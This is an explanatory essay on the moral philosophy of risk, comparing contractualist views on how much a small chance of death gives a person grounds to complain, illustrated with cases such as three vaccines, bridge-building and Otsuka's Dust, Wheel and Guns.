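# How Much a Small Chance of Death Counts Morally

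## What is a complaint against a risk, and what are the three answers?

The ethics of risk is the branch of moral philosophy that studies actions that might harm someone. Much of it concerns small chances of death that fall on many people at once. Cars, aircraft and vaccines, for example, all kill a few of the people they reach. Usually nobody can tell beforehand who will die, and each person's chance is tiny. Philosophers disagree about how much that chance counts. Some hold that a one-in-a-million chance of death gives a person a millionth of the objection they would have to certain death. Others think so small a chance gives no objection at all. A third group holds that the person who ends up dying can object in full, however unlikely their death was. The disagreement matters in practice because governments have to decide how much danger one person may have to bear for other people's benefit,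 and how much money to spend on reducing it.

### Complaints and contractualism

In this literature, a complaint is the objection one person can make, on their own behalf, to an action or policy that is worse for them than some alternative. The idea belongs to moral theories based on what people can justify to each other one at a time. The most developed of these is contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On Scanlon's account, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* points out that nobody has to actually reject the principle.

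Whether an objection is reasonable depends on how it compares with other people's objections to the alternatives. Suppose a principle would leave Ann with a broken arm, while every alternative would leave somebody else with a broken back. Ann has an objection, but it would be unreasonable of her to insist on it once she sees what the alternatives would do to the other person. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, calls this the Greater Burden Principle. It suggests finding the strongest complaint that any single person has against each available principle, then choosing the principle whose strongest complaint is the weakest.

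That procedure never adds different people's complaints together. Adding them, so that many small complaints can outweigh one large one, is called aggregation, and Scanlon's best-known example is meant to show what is wrong with it. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. If their annoyance adds up, then with enough viewers Jones must be left to suffer. Most people think that is plainly wrong. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, traces the appeal of complaint-based theories to this kind of case, where a utilitarian who sums everyone's benefits and burdens wrongly treats them as if they all belonged to one person.

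If we can't add up different people's complaints, it is hard to explain why we should save the greater number. Suppose five swimmers are stranded on one rock and one swimmer on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock before the tide covers both. Each of the six has the same complaint against being left to drown. None of the five can strengthen their complaint by citing the other four deaths, because those deaths would not happen to them. A strict one-by-one comparison therefore ends in a tie, which might mean tossing a coin, but nearly everyone thinks the lifeguard should save the five. Scanlon tried to justify saving the five by letting the additional people break the tie, but philosophers still disagree about whether this is a form of aggregation.

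### Before and after

Risk is a problem for this way of thinking because a person's complaint can look very different depending on when we measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Bob, who lives in a large city, drives everywhere and benefits every day from other people's driving. One morning, while he is walking his dog, a car hits and kills him. The driver did nothing wrong. Before the accident, Bob had a very small chance of dying this way and was nearly certain to benefit greatly, so he had little to object to in a principle that permits driving. His complaint looks much stronger after the accident, because he died as a result of driving that the principle permits.

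We can judge a policy ex ante, by the prospects it gives each person beforehand, or ex post, by how people fare in its possible outcomes. Steuwer finds the usual way of drawing this contrast unhelpful, since a theory of risk has to guide people who do not yet know the outcome. But they often know much about it, and may know that somebody will die without knowing who. An ex post contractualist can then recognize, in advance, a complaint on behalf of whoever will die.

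An example from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau illustrates the difference. One hundred labourers are about to till a field with an unexploded mine in it. If the mine stays there, exactly one of them will hit it and be injured. Only one person can find and remove it, and doing so in the bad weather will certainly give that person pneumonia. Call the harm of the pneumonia 1 and the harm of the injury 10. Ex ante, each labourer has a 1% chance of the injury, and so has a complaint of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 against leaving the mine where it is. The person who could remove it has a complaint of 1 against having to do so, and may therefore refuse. Ex post, one labourer has a complaint of 10, so the mine must be removed.

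Scanlon was on the ex post side in 1998. By 2013, as Suikkanen notes, he had come round to the ex ante view.

### The three answers

Let *p* be the chance of death that a policy gives one person, and let *H* be the size of the complaint that person would have if the death were certain. There are then three main proposals for the size of the actual complaint, *C*:

- Proportional discounting: *C* = *p* × *H*.
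- The cutoff view: *C* = 0 if *p* is below some threshold *t*. At or above *t* the complaint is weighted by its probability, in the simplest version as *p* × *H* again.
- The full-weight view: *C* = *H*, whatever *p* is.

Most ex ante contractualists have proportional discounting in mind. Suikkanen describes them as multiplying each possible burden by its likelihood and adding up the results for that one person, much as someone might when weighing their own gamble. Adding within one life is not aggregation in the sense above. The full-weight view fits the ex post perspective, where the complaint belongs to whoever is actually harmed and the odds they faced earlier do not weaken it.

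The cutoff view comes from a worry about rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) takes the problem from Robert Nozick, who asked in 1974 how small the probability of a rights-violating harm can be and still violate a right. If any increase in someone's chance of death did so, nobody could permissibly drive a car in a town where other people live. A threshold is the obvious way to avoid this result. Nozick doubted it because the tradition he was working in has no such minimum for harms that are certain, and even stealing a penny counts as theft.

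### One policy, two versions

Suppose a policy gives each of 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of death. That is nearly everyone alive, since Our World in Data (2023) puts the world's population at about 8.2 billion in 2025. Leave aside what the policy is for, and assume that death would be equally bad for everybody. The individual risk, meaning the probability that one given person dies from this source, is 1/1,000,000. Multiplying it by the number of people exposed gives the expected deaths:

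8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

The figure of 8,000 is an average over possible outcomes, and very different policies can have the same average. Plus Magazine describes a one-in-a-million chance as a game in which someone tosses 20 coins and dies if they all land heads (the exact chance is 1 in 1,048,576). The whole world can play this game in two ways.

In the separate version, each person throws their own coins. With so many independent throws, the number of deaths will nearly always fall within 200 or so of 8,000, and the chance that nobody dies is smaller than one in 10 to the power of 3,000. In the shared version, a single throw covers all of humanity. There is a one in a million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. Expected deaths are again 8,000, although it is now impossible for 8,000 people to die. Whether the difference between the two versions matters morally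 is a separate dispute.

Under proportional discounting, each person's complaint is *H*/1,000,000 in both versions. Under the cutoff view, it is either *H*/1,000,000 or zero, depending on where the threshold lies. The full-weight formula gives *H* in both, which is harder to accept in the shared version. About 8,000 people will die in the separate version, and it seems fair to let them object to their deaths in full, but in the shared version by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists should discount the complaint of "the worst-off" person, whoever that turns out to be, by the chance that this person comes to no harm. This change would leave the strongest complaint at almost *H* in the separate version and reduce it to *H*/1,000,000 in the shared one.

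How small is one in a million? Risk analysts have a unit for it, the micromort, which according to Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* the engineer Ronald Howard coined in 1980. Running a marathon costs about seven micromorts and a general anaesthetic about ten. For American roads, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the federal road safety agency, counts an estimated 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million vehicle miles. That comes to one micromort for every 91 miles. In the first half of 2026 the rate fell to 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, which stretches the distance to about 98 miles. (Both counts include pedestrians, so this is not quite the driver's own risk.)

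Yearly figures are also useful for comparison. The National Safety Council's *Your odds of dying from an accidental opioid overdose* lists lifetime odds of death by cause for the United States, using data for 2024. The National Safety Council's *Odds of Dying* explains that these come from dividing one-year odds by a life expectancy of 79 years, so multiplying by 79 recovers the yearly chance:

| Cause of death (US, 2024) | Lifetime odds | Chance per year, in millionths |
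|---|---|---|
| Fall | 1 in 89 | 142 |
| Motor-vehicle crash | 1 in 101 | 125 |
| Drowning | 1 in 1,025 | 12 |
| Fire or smoke | 1 in 1,365 | 9 |
| Cataclysmic storm | 1 in 14,115 | 0.9 |
| Dog attack | 1 in 33,899 | 0.4 |
| Hornet, wasp and bee stings | 1 in 42,626 | 0.3 |

These are national averages, and someone who never swims has a different chance of drowning from someone who surfs. Still, the policy in the example would add about as much to an average American's chance of death as a year's exposure to violent storms. Lightning killed too few people in 2024 for the Council to calculate odds.

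StatisticsTimes gives a worldwide death rate of 7.67 per thousand people for 2025, or about 21 micromorts a day. So for the average person the policy adds as much risk as a little over an hour of ordinary life. Similarly, the policy's total of 8,000 deaths is slightly more than the 7,207 people who die every hour according to IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock*. But 8,000 is also more than a fifth of a year's deaths on American roads, which nobody regards as negligible.

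### Weighing complaints and combining them

The three formulas fix the size of one person's complaint. They leave open what to do with 8 billion of them, and it is easy to run the two questions together. Someone who accepts proportional discounting may add complaints up or may refuse to, and the same goes for the other two views. For the separate version of the policy, the combinations come out as follows:

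| | Strongest single complaint | Sum of all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional discounting | *H*/1,000,000 | 8,000 *H* |
| Cutoff view, threshold above one in a million | 0 | 0 |
| Cutoff view, threshold at or below one in a million | *H*/1,000,000 | 8,000 *H* |
| Full-weight view | *H* | about 8,000 *H* |

Proportional discounting with aggregation is the counting of expected deaths. A utilitarian would normally count this way, as would many risk analysts. The encyclopedia's *Risk* entry reports that probability times severity is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines. Without aggregation, the number of people makes no difference. The strongest complaint is a millionth of *H* whether the policy endangers 8 billion people or eight, though expected deaths differ by a factor of a billion.

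The two rules can also recommend opposite choices. In a case from the same entry, one option exposes a single person to a 0.9 probability of death, and the other exposes each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so anyone who adds complaints together must choose the first option. The strongest individual complaints are 0.9 *H* and 0.01 *H*, so anyone who compares complaints one by one will choose the second. Both sides accept *p* × *H* as the strength of a complaint and disagree only about whether to add complaints together.

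The full-weight row is best read as counting only the complaints of the people who die. If all 8 billion people had a complaint of *H* merely because they faced the risk, a one-in-a-million chance of death for everybody would be as objectionable as killing everybody, which no one believes. About 8,000 people die, so the total matches the one from proportional discounting. In the separate version, then, someone who is willing to add up complaints has little reason to choose between these two views. The choice matters to those who refuse to add, because the strongest individual complaint is a million times larger under full weight than under proportional discounting.

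Steuwer opens with a case that puts contractualists in this position. A government can contain a deadly pathogen in one of two ways. Under the first, a known man in Florida will lose his leg. The second will release a dust cloud over California that kills exactly one of 40 million residents, and nobody can find out in time which one. Almost everyone would sacrifice the leg to save the life. But if each Californian's complaint is only a forty-millionth of *H*, it is, as Steuwer says, rather trivial, and the man in Florida has a far stronger one. Adding the 40 million complaints together would restore a full *H* and save the Californian, but adding complaints would also let those of the football fans outweigh Jones's.

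## Why might a complaint shrink in proportion to the chance of harm?

Proportional discounting leaves the doomed Californian with a forty-millionth of a complaint, so it needs good arguments in its favour. One of the two main arguments starts from what a sensible person would choose for themselves. The other starts from what would happen to ordinary life if improbable harms counted as much as certain ones.

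### Three vaccines

The first argument has its best-known statement in Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. A virus will kill one million children unless doctors give them one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed. There is a 0.1% chance that it fails completely and the child dies, and each child's outcome is independent of the others'.
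- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed and is certain to fail for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify by their genes.

Vaccines 2 and 3 would both lead to about 1,000 deaths. For Vaccine 2 this is only an average, but the chance that every child survives is less than one in 10 to the power of 400. An ex post contractualist therefore treats the two alike and prefers Vaccine 1 to both, because a child will die under either, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg. Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. He thinks the ex post contractualist overlooks the difference between knowing that some child will die and knowing which child will die.

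To defend this ranking, Frick shrinks the case to a single child, Clara. What would a parent choose for her if Clara's own interests were all that mattered? Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, puts illustrative numbers on the choice. Let a life in full health be worth 10, death 0, and a life with one paralysed leg 8. We then find Clara's expected utility under each vaccine by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

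- Vaccine 1: 8.
- Vaccine 2: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

The parent should choose Vaccine 2, which is better for Clara as long as a paralysed leg would reduce the value of a healthy life by more than a thousandth. Every other child is in the same position, and giving them Vaccine 2 doesn't affect Clara's chances. So a million prudent parents, each thinking only of one child, would all ask for Vaccine 2. Frick concludes that contractualists should accept what economists call the ex ante Pareto principle, under which we should choose an option if it gives everyone a higher expected utility than any alternative does.

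Reducing complaints in proportion to the chance of harm suits contractualism because it lets the doctors justify their choice to everyone. They can tell the parents of a child who died that, given what anyone knew at the time, they did the best they could for that child. If they choose Vaccine 1 instead, they must tell a million children that each has lost the use of a leg to prevent a death that would almost certainly have been another child's.

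Rüger's numbers also give the size of the complaints in each pairing, if we measure a complaint by how much worse a child's prospects are than under the alternative:

| Choice | Strongest complaint against the first | Strongest complaint against the second | Frick's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 or 2 | 1.99 (every child) | none | Vaccine 2 |
| Vaccine 1 or 3 | 2 (the 999,000) | 8 (the doomed 1,000) | Vaccine 1 |
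| Vaccine 2 or 3 | 0.01 (the 999,000) | 9.99 (the doomed 1,000) | Vaccine 2 |

The 0.01 in the last row is a loss of 10 discounted in proportion to its probability, one in a thousand. The doomed children's complaint in the middle row is 8, not 10, because their alternative was a life with a paralysed leg. Rüger thinks Frick overlooks this, though it doesn't change the verdict. Frick disagrees with utilitarians about the last row. Vaccines 2 and 3 both produce an expected total of 9,990,000 units of well-being, so someone who only adds up well-being has no reason to prefer either.

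Rüger calls the argument from Clara "very seductive" but rejects it. He imagines a version of Vaccine 3 in which doctors have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 with the fatal gene, but a computer failure has erased the names. It is already settled which children will die, but nobody can find out. As far as anyone can tell, each child's prospects are the same as under Vaccine 2, so the prudent parent would accept this vaccine too. But then giving the vaccine is permissible while the names are missing and impermissible if somebody restores the database, which Rüger finds hard to believe. Frick seems committed to this result, since he allows the doctors to go ahead in a similar case, where a test could identify the doomed children but would be very expensive. Ex ante contractualists who share Rüger's discomfort can follow Steuwer and discount only for objective chance, not for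 ignorance.

### When one person takes the risk and another gets the benefit

Clara's parent weighs a risk to Clara against a benefit to Clara, but many policies put a risk on one person to benefit another. Someone who lives under a flight path and never flies bears a small risk so that other people can go on holiday, and prudent reasoning on that person's behalf wouldn't recommend accepting it. In such cases, the defender of discounting needs to show that a small chance of death gives a person only a weak claim against other people's interests.

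In Rüger's retelling, Frick compares two people. We can either save Ann from certain death or lower Bob's risk of death from 3% to 1%. Almost everybody would save Ann, and Rüger agrees they'd be right. Frick then replaces Bob with 100 miners, each facing the same 3% risk, and Ann with a miner trapped underground. A costly rescue would save the trapped miner, while spending the same money on safety would lower everyone else's risk to 1% and save two lives on average. None of the 100 has a stronger claim than Bob had, so if we refuse to add claims together, we have to rescue the trapped miner.

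The judgment about Ann and Bob is, I think, about as secure as judgments in this field get. It shows that probability affects the strength of a claim when one person's claim is weighed against another's. Extending it to the 100 miners also depends on the ban on aggregation, so anyone who doubts the ban can accept the judgment about Ann and Bob but resist the one about the miners. Rüger also doubts Frick's assumption that ex post contractualists must spend the money on safety. They could point out that the chance of saving two or more of the future victims is only about 60%.

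### Aircraft and bridges

The second argument for discounting is less tidy and probably persuades more people. Aaron James presents it as one half of a dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If contractualists let people object on the basis of actual outcomes (the ex post view), they can't easily justify the risks that most public policy creates. The usual examples are flying aircraft and building bridges. Rahul Kumar made the same criticism of the ex post view in "Risking and Wronging" (2015).

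Building a large bridge might take 1,000 workers, one of whom will almost certainly die in the construction. If we judge complaints by outcomes, that worker has a complaint of *H*, the full complaint against death. A commuter's complaint against losing some time each day without the bridge is far weaker than *H*, and commuters may not pool their complaints, so nobody may build the bridge. With proportional discounting, each worker's complaint falls to *H*/1,000, less whatever the wages are worth to them, and a commuter who stands to lose an hour a day for thirty years may well have a stronger one. Fried (2012) makes the general point in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, arguing that the principles that don't collapse into aggregation "would rule out all action" if extended to everyday risky conduct.

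The other half of James's dilemma is that a contractualist who looks only at expected outcomes may recommend the same things as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. James thinks contractualists can avoid this. The choice between Vaccines 2 and 3 supports him, since cost-benefit analysis is indifferent between them and the ex ante contractualist isn't. Fried is less hopeful. In *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, she grants that the ex ante version removes one paradox from Scanlon's theory, but thinks it introduces equally serious problems that confine it to a few stylized cases.

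The argument from aircraft and bridges shows only that a theory must not let one improbable death rule out everything. Proportional discounting meets that requirement, but so does a cutoff that sets tiny risks at zero, and so perhaps do rules about taking proper care, which Scanlon started with.

### Scanlon changes his mind

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon considered discounting a person's complaint by the likelihood of harm and decided against it. He used the likelihood instead to judge how much care someone had to take. A principle requiring pilots and builders to take reasonable precautions would be acceptable, but people could reasonably reject one that demanded much more because it would be too confining. On this account, the victim of an accident keeps a full complaint, but others can answer it by pointing to how much a stricter principle would have restricted them.

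The example that helped to unsettle this position was about something else. Voorhoeve (2007), in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, was interested in when people may complain about harms they could have avoided. A town has to remove some hazardous material, and anyone who goes outdoors that day may breathe in particles that damage the lungs. Officials can choose between two campaigns:

- Inform Everyone sends every resident a standard warning. One person, whom Voorhoeve calls Curious, will find the warning so intriguing that she goes to look at the site.
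- Vivid Warning spends more on each leaflet, with images frightening enough to keep even the curious at home, but it reaches fewer people. One person, Walker, never hears about the danger and goes out for his daily stroll.

Either way one person suffers severe and permanent lung damage, and the officials can't know in advance who it will be. Most people would rather protect Walker, since Curious could have stayed at home. Scanlon explained this by saying that the warning put Curious in a good enough position, because warnings are generally useful to people. Voorhoeve replied that Curious would have been better off without this warning, and that the officials knew this would be true of somebody like her.

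Scanlon (2013), in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, diagnosed this as a problem about risk and conceded that contractualists should sometimes assess a risk of harm ex ante. That would help because, although the warning only harmed Curious in the end, it was good for her to receive beforehand, when she might have been any resident and the warning would keep almost everyone indoors. But this doesn't settle which campaign to choose. If nobody has any idea who will turn out to be Curious or Walker, every resident has the same small chance of lung damage under both campaigns.

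According to Rüger, Scanlon credited an early draft of Frick's paper with changing his mind. Some people overstate this concession. The word "sometimes" leaves room for cases where the outcome still determines the strength of a complaint, and saying that prospects matter doesn't commit Scanlon to the stronger claim that *C* = *p* × *H*.

### Why a straight line?

If a complaint gets weaker as the harm gets less likely, it could do so in many different ways. If its strength varied with the square of the probability, a one-in-a-thousand chance of death would count for a millionth of *H*. If it varied with the square root, that chance would count for about a thirtieth of *H*.

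The standard theory of rational choice, which Frick uses to describe the prudent parent, gives one reason to prefer a straight line. When the only possibilities are living and dying, the expected loss from a risk is the probability of dying, *p*, multiplied by the difference in value between the two, so it is proportional to *p* whatever those values are. But the argument from prudence doesn't depend on the standard theory. It requires only that a sensible parent would pick Vaccine 2, and parents who weigh chances in a somewhat nonlinear way would pick it too. So Clara's case supports discounting in general much better than it supports the exact formula.

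A better reason, to my mind the best available, has to do with adding up risks within one life. Say that a person faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from a single factory, and that the owner then splits the business into 1,000 firms, each of which imposes a one-in-a-million chance. The danger to that person is the same, near enough. Here is what happens to the complaints:

| Rule for one complaint | Against the single factory | Total against the 1,000 firms |
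|---|---|---|
| *p* × *H* | *H*/1,000 | *H*/1,000 |
| *p*² × *H* | *H*/1,000,000 | *H*/1,000,000,000 |
| √*p* × *H* | about *H*/32 | *H* |

Under the squared rule, the owner can make complaints almost disappear by dividing the business. Under the square-root rule, the same division can make a small risk count as much as certain death. The division makes no difference only if complaints are proportional to the chance of harm. No contractualist should object to adding these complaints together, because they all belong to one person. Scanlon (2025) emphasizes this kind of accumulation in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*. Borrowing an example from Derek Parfit, he considers acts of pollution that each shorten people's lives by less than a minute but can together seriously burden each person. He takes this as a reason to assess principles, which govern what many people do over many years, instead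 of single acts.

In the same paper, Scanlon holds that the strength of a reason does not always depend only on the size of the benefit or harm behind it. An extra year of life, for example, may give someone a stronger claim if they would otherwise be very badly off. He also thinks people have strong reasons to want security, by which he means justified confidence that others will not treat them in certain ways. Scanlon is writing about years of life and hours of pain, and he doesn't apply the point to probabilities. If it does apply to them, two risks with the same *p* and the same *H* could justify complaints of different strengths, for instance because one of them leaves people unable to feel safe at home. Proportional discounting would then be a good rule of thumb for the harm itself, but it would miss other parts of the complaint.

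### Cautious people

Whose attitude to risk should set the discount? Much of what we call risk aversion doesn't affect it. Someone who prefers a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100 may get less out of the second $50 than the first, and the standard theory accounts for that by adjusting the values of the outcomes. In our case, that would change *H* but not the straight line. But some people also dislike risk itself. The philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that they can be rational, and has developed a theory in which a person may give the worse outcomes of a gamble more weight than their probabilities.

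Suppose Clara's parent is cautious in Buchak's sense and squares the chance of the good outcome before multiplying. Vaccine 2 is now worth 0.999² × 10, or about 9.98, which is still far better than Vaccine 1's 8. The loss from the risk has doubled, from 0.01 to 0.02. Squaring roughly doubles the loss from any small chance of death *p*, because 1 − (1 − *p*)² is very nearly 2*p*. A one-in-a-million risk therefore counts as two millionths of *H*. With this sort of caution, complaints against small risks are larger but still roughly proportional to the risks. On Rüger's numbers, Clara's parent would choose Vaccine 1 only if we replaced the square with something like the 224th power.

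Caution matters more when the risks are large. On the same numbers, a parent who follows the standard theory should choose Vaccine 2 even if it kills nearly one child in five. I doubt many parents would. Squaring lowers the limit to about one in nine, which still seems high, and perhaps 8 is too low a value for a life with one paralysed leg. Some people also put a special value on certainty, so their curve jumps at the start, and even the tiniest chance of death lowers an option's value by a fixed amount. But a parent who felt this way could never drive Clara to the cinema, and it is hard to call a principle unreasonable because it fails to satisfy such a parent.

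The harder problem is that people differ in their attitudes to risk. Scharding, in *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020), objects that existing contractualist approaches ignore these differences, and that some people could reasonably reject the levels of risk those approaches allow. Scharding proposes using the population's average risk preference, which has the practical advantage of giving one answer for everybody. This is an odd position for a contractualist, however, because a person who is more cautious than average can raise the same objection that Scharding raised against the other approaches. Letting each person's complaint reflect their own attitude to risk would avoid this, but it might also let the most cautious person in the country veto driving.

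Scanlon's theory offers a position between these. As Voorhoeve explains, it assesses principles by "generic reasons", which people have because of general facts about their situation, and ignores individual peculiarities. Scanlon favors this partly because finding out everyone's special circumstances would take a lot of effort and leave people unsure of what they owe. On this approach, anyone could reasonably insist on a standard degree of caution, but unusually anxious people couldn't demand more. Nobody has said exactly what the standard degree is. For small risks, this uncertainty might change the strength of a complaint by a factor of about two, which is tiny compared with the factor of a million that separates the three answers.

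### The child who dies

This will all seem irrelevant to the parents of a child who dies after receiving Vaccine 2. Their child lost an entire life, and their complaint is about the death. It seems wrong to tell them that their complaint counts only a thousandth as much because the death was unlikely.

Defenders of discounting reply that complaints test whether a decision was justifiable, and the doctors had to decide before anyone knew who would die. If the size of a complaint depended on how things turned out, whether the doctors acted wrongly could depend on luck. Fried regards this as the central paradox of Scanlon's original theory. Something terrible can happen to a person without anyone having wronged them. The parents have every reason to grieve, and the doctors to feel awful, even though Vaccine 2 was the right choice.

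I find this reply convincing where a death comes as a real surprise. It is weaker for Vaccine 2, because the doctors knew that about 1,000 children would die and can't attribute the deaths to bad luck in the same way. The argument from prudence also shows only that Vaccine 2 was the best choice for Clara. That makes her complaint small only if complaints depend on prospects, which is the point in dispute. Someone could agree that the doctors chose correctly and still think that a child who dies has a full complaint, which the doctors owe it to her family to answer in some other way.

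One way to answer the complaint is to pay compensation. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that the ex ante view has trouble explaining why victims should get any. One response is that prudent people would want compensation as a form of insurance. This works well for drivers, who all impose risks on one another and would all gain from cover, but less well for the person under the flight path. Before any accident, that person's claim to a future payment is discounted by the same tiny probability as the complaint about dying, and the passengers who would have to pay can object that they get nothing in return.

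## Does proportional discounting make it too easy to endanger large numbers of people?

If we may not add people's complaints together, proportional discounting makes a policy no harder to justify when it endangers more people. Suppose a policy gives everybody a one-in-40-million chance of death. Each person has the same trivial complaint whether the policy applies to a village or to a country of a billion people, although it would almost certainly kill nobody in the village and about 25 people in the country.

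Take the choice between saving Bob Johnson's leg in Florida and saving an unknown life in California. Suppose that losing a leg is about as bad as having one paralysed, which scored 2 in the vaccine example, on a scale where death scores 10. Bob then has a complaint of 2, while each of the 40 million Californians has a complaint of 10/40,000,000, which is eight million times weaker. The complaints would be equal only if each Californian's chance of death rose to one in five, which would mean 8 million expected deaths. Hardly anybody could accept letting seven million Californians die to save Bob's leg, but someone who compares discounted complaints one by one must do so if everyone in the state has the same chance of being among the dead.

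### Dust, Wheel and Guns

Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, devised a sequence of cases that tests where discounting goes wrong. Steuwer retells it. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the American Midwest, and the government can stop it in a way that costs Bob his leg or in a way that endangers California. The danger to California takes a different form in each case:

- Dust: a cloud of dust kills the one Californian who has a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody can find out in time who that is.
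- Wheel: a gigantic roulette wheel spins in the sky and drops a single ball, which kills exactly one person. Nothing settles beforehand whom it will hit.
- Guns: a gun in the sky points at each Californian. Each gun has a one-in-40-million chance of firing, independently of the others.

Anyone in California would put their own chance of death at one in 40 million in all three cases, and the expected number of deaths is always one. In Guns, however, the actual number may differ, with a 37% chance that everyone survives, a 63% chance that at least one person dies, a 26% chance that at least two do and an 8% chance that at least three do.

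Otsuka thinks the government should sacrifice the leg in Wheel, just as it should in Dust. Ordinary proportional discounting favors endangering California in all three cases. Steuwer agrees with Otsuka about Dust, but with proportional discounters about Wheel and Guns.

### Chance and ignorance

Steuwer distinguishes objective chance from probability that reflects only our ignorance. Before someone tosses a fair coin, it has an objective chance of one half of landing heads. Once it has landed and someone has covered it, we would still say "one half", but only because we don't know how it landed. Steuwer's view, objective ex ante contractualism, discounts complaints for objective chance but not for ignorance.

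| Case | Chance of death, as far as any Californian knows | Highest objective chance that anyone faces | Steuwer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 1 in 40 million | 1 | Sacrifice the leg |
| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | The government may endanger California |
| Guns | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | The government may endanger California |

In Dust, "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" refers to the same person whatever the government does. That person is certain to die if the dust comes, so they have a full complaint, which outweighs Bob's. In Wheel, "the Californian whom the ball will hit" could refer to any of 40 million people, each of whom has at most a tiny chance of dying.

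Steuwer defends this by imagining that the president tries to justify the decision to the victim. Contractualism requires that an act be justifiable to each person. The president can address the Californian with the predisposition without knowing who that is, because there is one real person who has it. Before the wheel spins, though, there is no such person to address. Bob could fairly ask whose complaint requires him to lose his leg. There would be no answer even later, because the wheel never spins if the government spares California.

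Rüger, who rejects Steuwer's distinction, nevertheless has a case that shows why discounting for ignorance is a mistake. A villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. We must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where splinters will permanently disfigure the hostages and lower the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. (If we refuse to choose, he kills everyone.) When we can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will save Zeta. But suppose the boxes are opaque, so that each hostage has a 1/26 chance of being the one in danger. The expected value of each hostage's life is then:

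- If he shoots at the ordinary box: 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62.
- If he shoots at the other 25: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52.

Someone who discounts for ignorance must now let the villain kill. As Rüger observes, the number of hostages now matters too, even though it doesn't change what any one of them will suffer. With fewer than 20 people behind heavy glass, the answer would be the opposite. This is because a person who is equally likely to be anyone in the group has an expected value equal to the group's average, and the option with the highest average also has the highest total. So a contractualist who discounts for ignorance chooses as a utilitarian would. On Steuwer's view, the person behind ordinary glass has a full complaint whether or not we can see in.

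### The luckless and the doomed

Steuwer also thinks the distinction matters for fairness. Someone who loses a fair lottery has some grounds for complaint, but weaker grounds than someone who never had a chance of winning. Likewise, the victim in Wheel has a weaker complaint than the victim in Dust, who never had a chance of escaping.

Anatol Rapoport told a wartime story that illustrates this, presenting it as fact though he couldn't vouch for it. At an Allied air base in the South Pacific, only one pilot in four survived their assigned missions. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots would fly with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the rest would survive. This would have raised the survival rate to one in two, but the base rejected it. Steuwer thinks the base was right, and that the plan would be no better if all the pilots took off without knowing which planes had the heavy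 loads. Someone who discounts for ignorance about who will die should welcome that version, since it lowers each pilot's risk from 75% to 50%.

If officers draw lots for the planes, however, each pilot's objective risk before the draw is also only 50%. To block this argument, Steuwer borrows Frick's Decomposition Test, which requires each act to be justifiable when someone performs it. When the order to take off comes, the draw has already settled which half of the pilots will die. Many people judge similarly in a pair of cases from Frances Kamm, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They think a city may let ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills, but may not forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian in front of them, even when the delay would kill the five patients inside.

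The pilots case is weaker evidence than Steuwer suggests. If the plan is rejected, 25 more of every hundred pilots die, and it is far from obvious that avoiding doom justifies those deaths. Nir Eyal has suggested that what troubles people is that the commanders, rather than the enemy, would be killing the pilots. Steuwer replies that the case would feel the same if saboteurs had drained the fuel and the commanders merely failed to call the planes back. The Decomposition Test also makes a great deal depend on timing. If the roulette wheel stopped above somebody's house and an official then had to press a button to release the ball, that person would be doomed, and pressing the button would be wrong.

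### Are there any objective chances?

If the laws of physics fix everything that happens, the ball in Wheel was always going to hit a particular person. Wheel is then no different from Dust, and every future victim of a road accident is already doomed. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at the physical level, and thinks a moral theory is much less attractive if it needs them.

Steuwer answers that chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. Even if every particle obeys strict laws, we couldn't predict how the next coin toss will land from a complete history of people, coins and cars. This everyday level is the one that matters for ethics, because it contains the options people have. Somebody can choose to flip a coin, but can't choose to flip it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. Road accidents are matters of chance at this level, so driving remains permissible.

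This is a reasonable account of coins, but it fits awkwardly with Dust. Steuwer needs a description of the world that is too coarse to include the exact force on a coin but fine enough to include a gene. Nobody can see a gene either, or identify its carrier in time to make a difference. A history of the world that mentioned only people and everyday objects might leave the identity of the dust's victim as undetermined as that of the wheel's victim.

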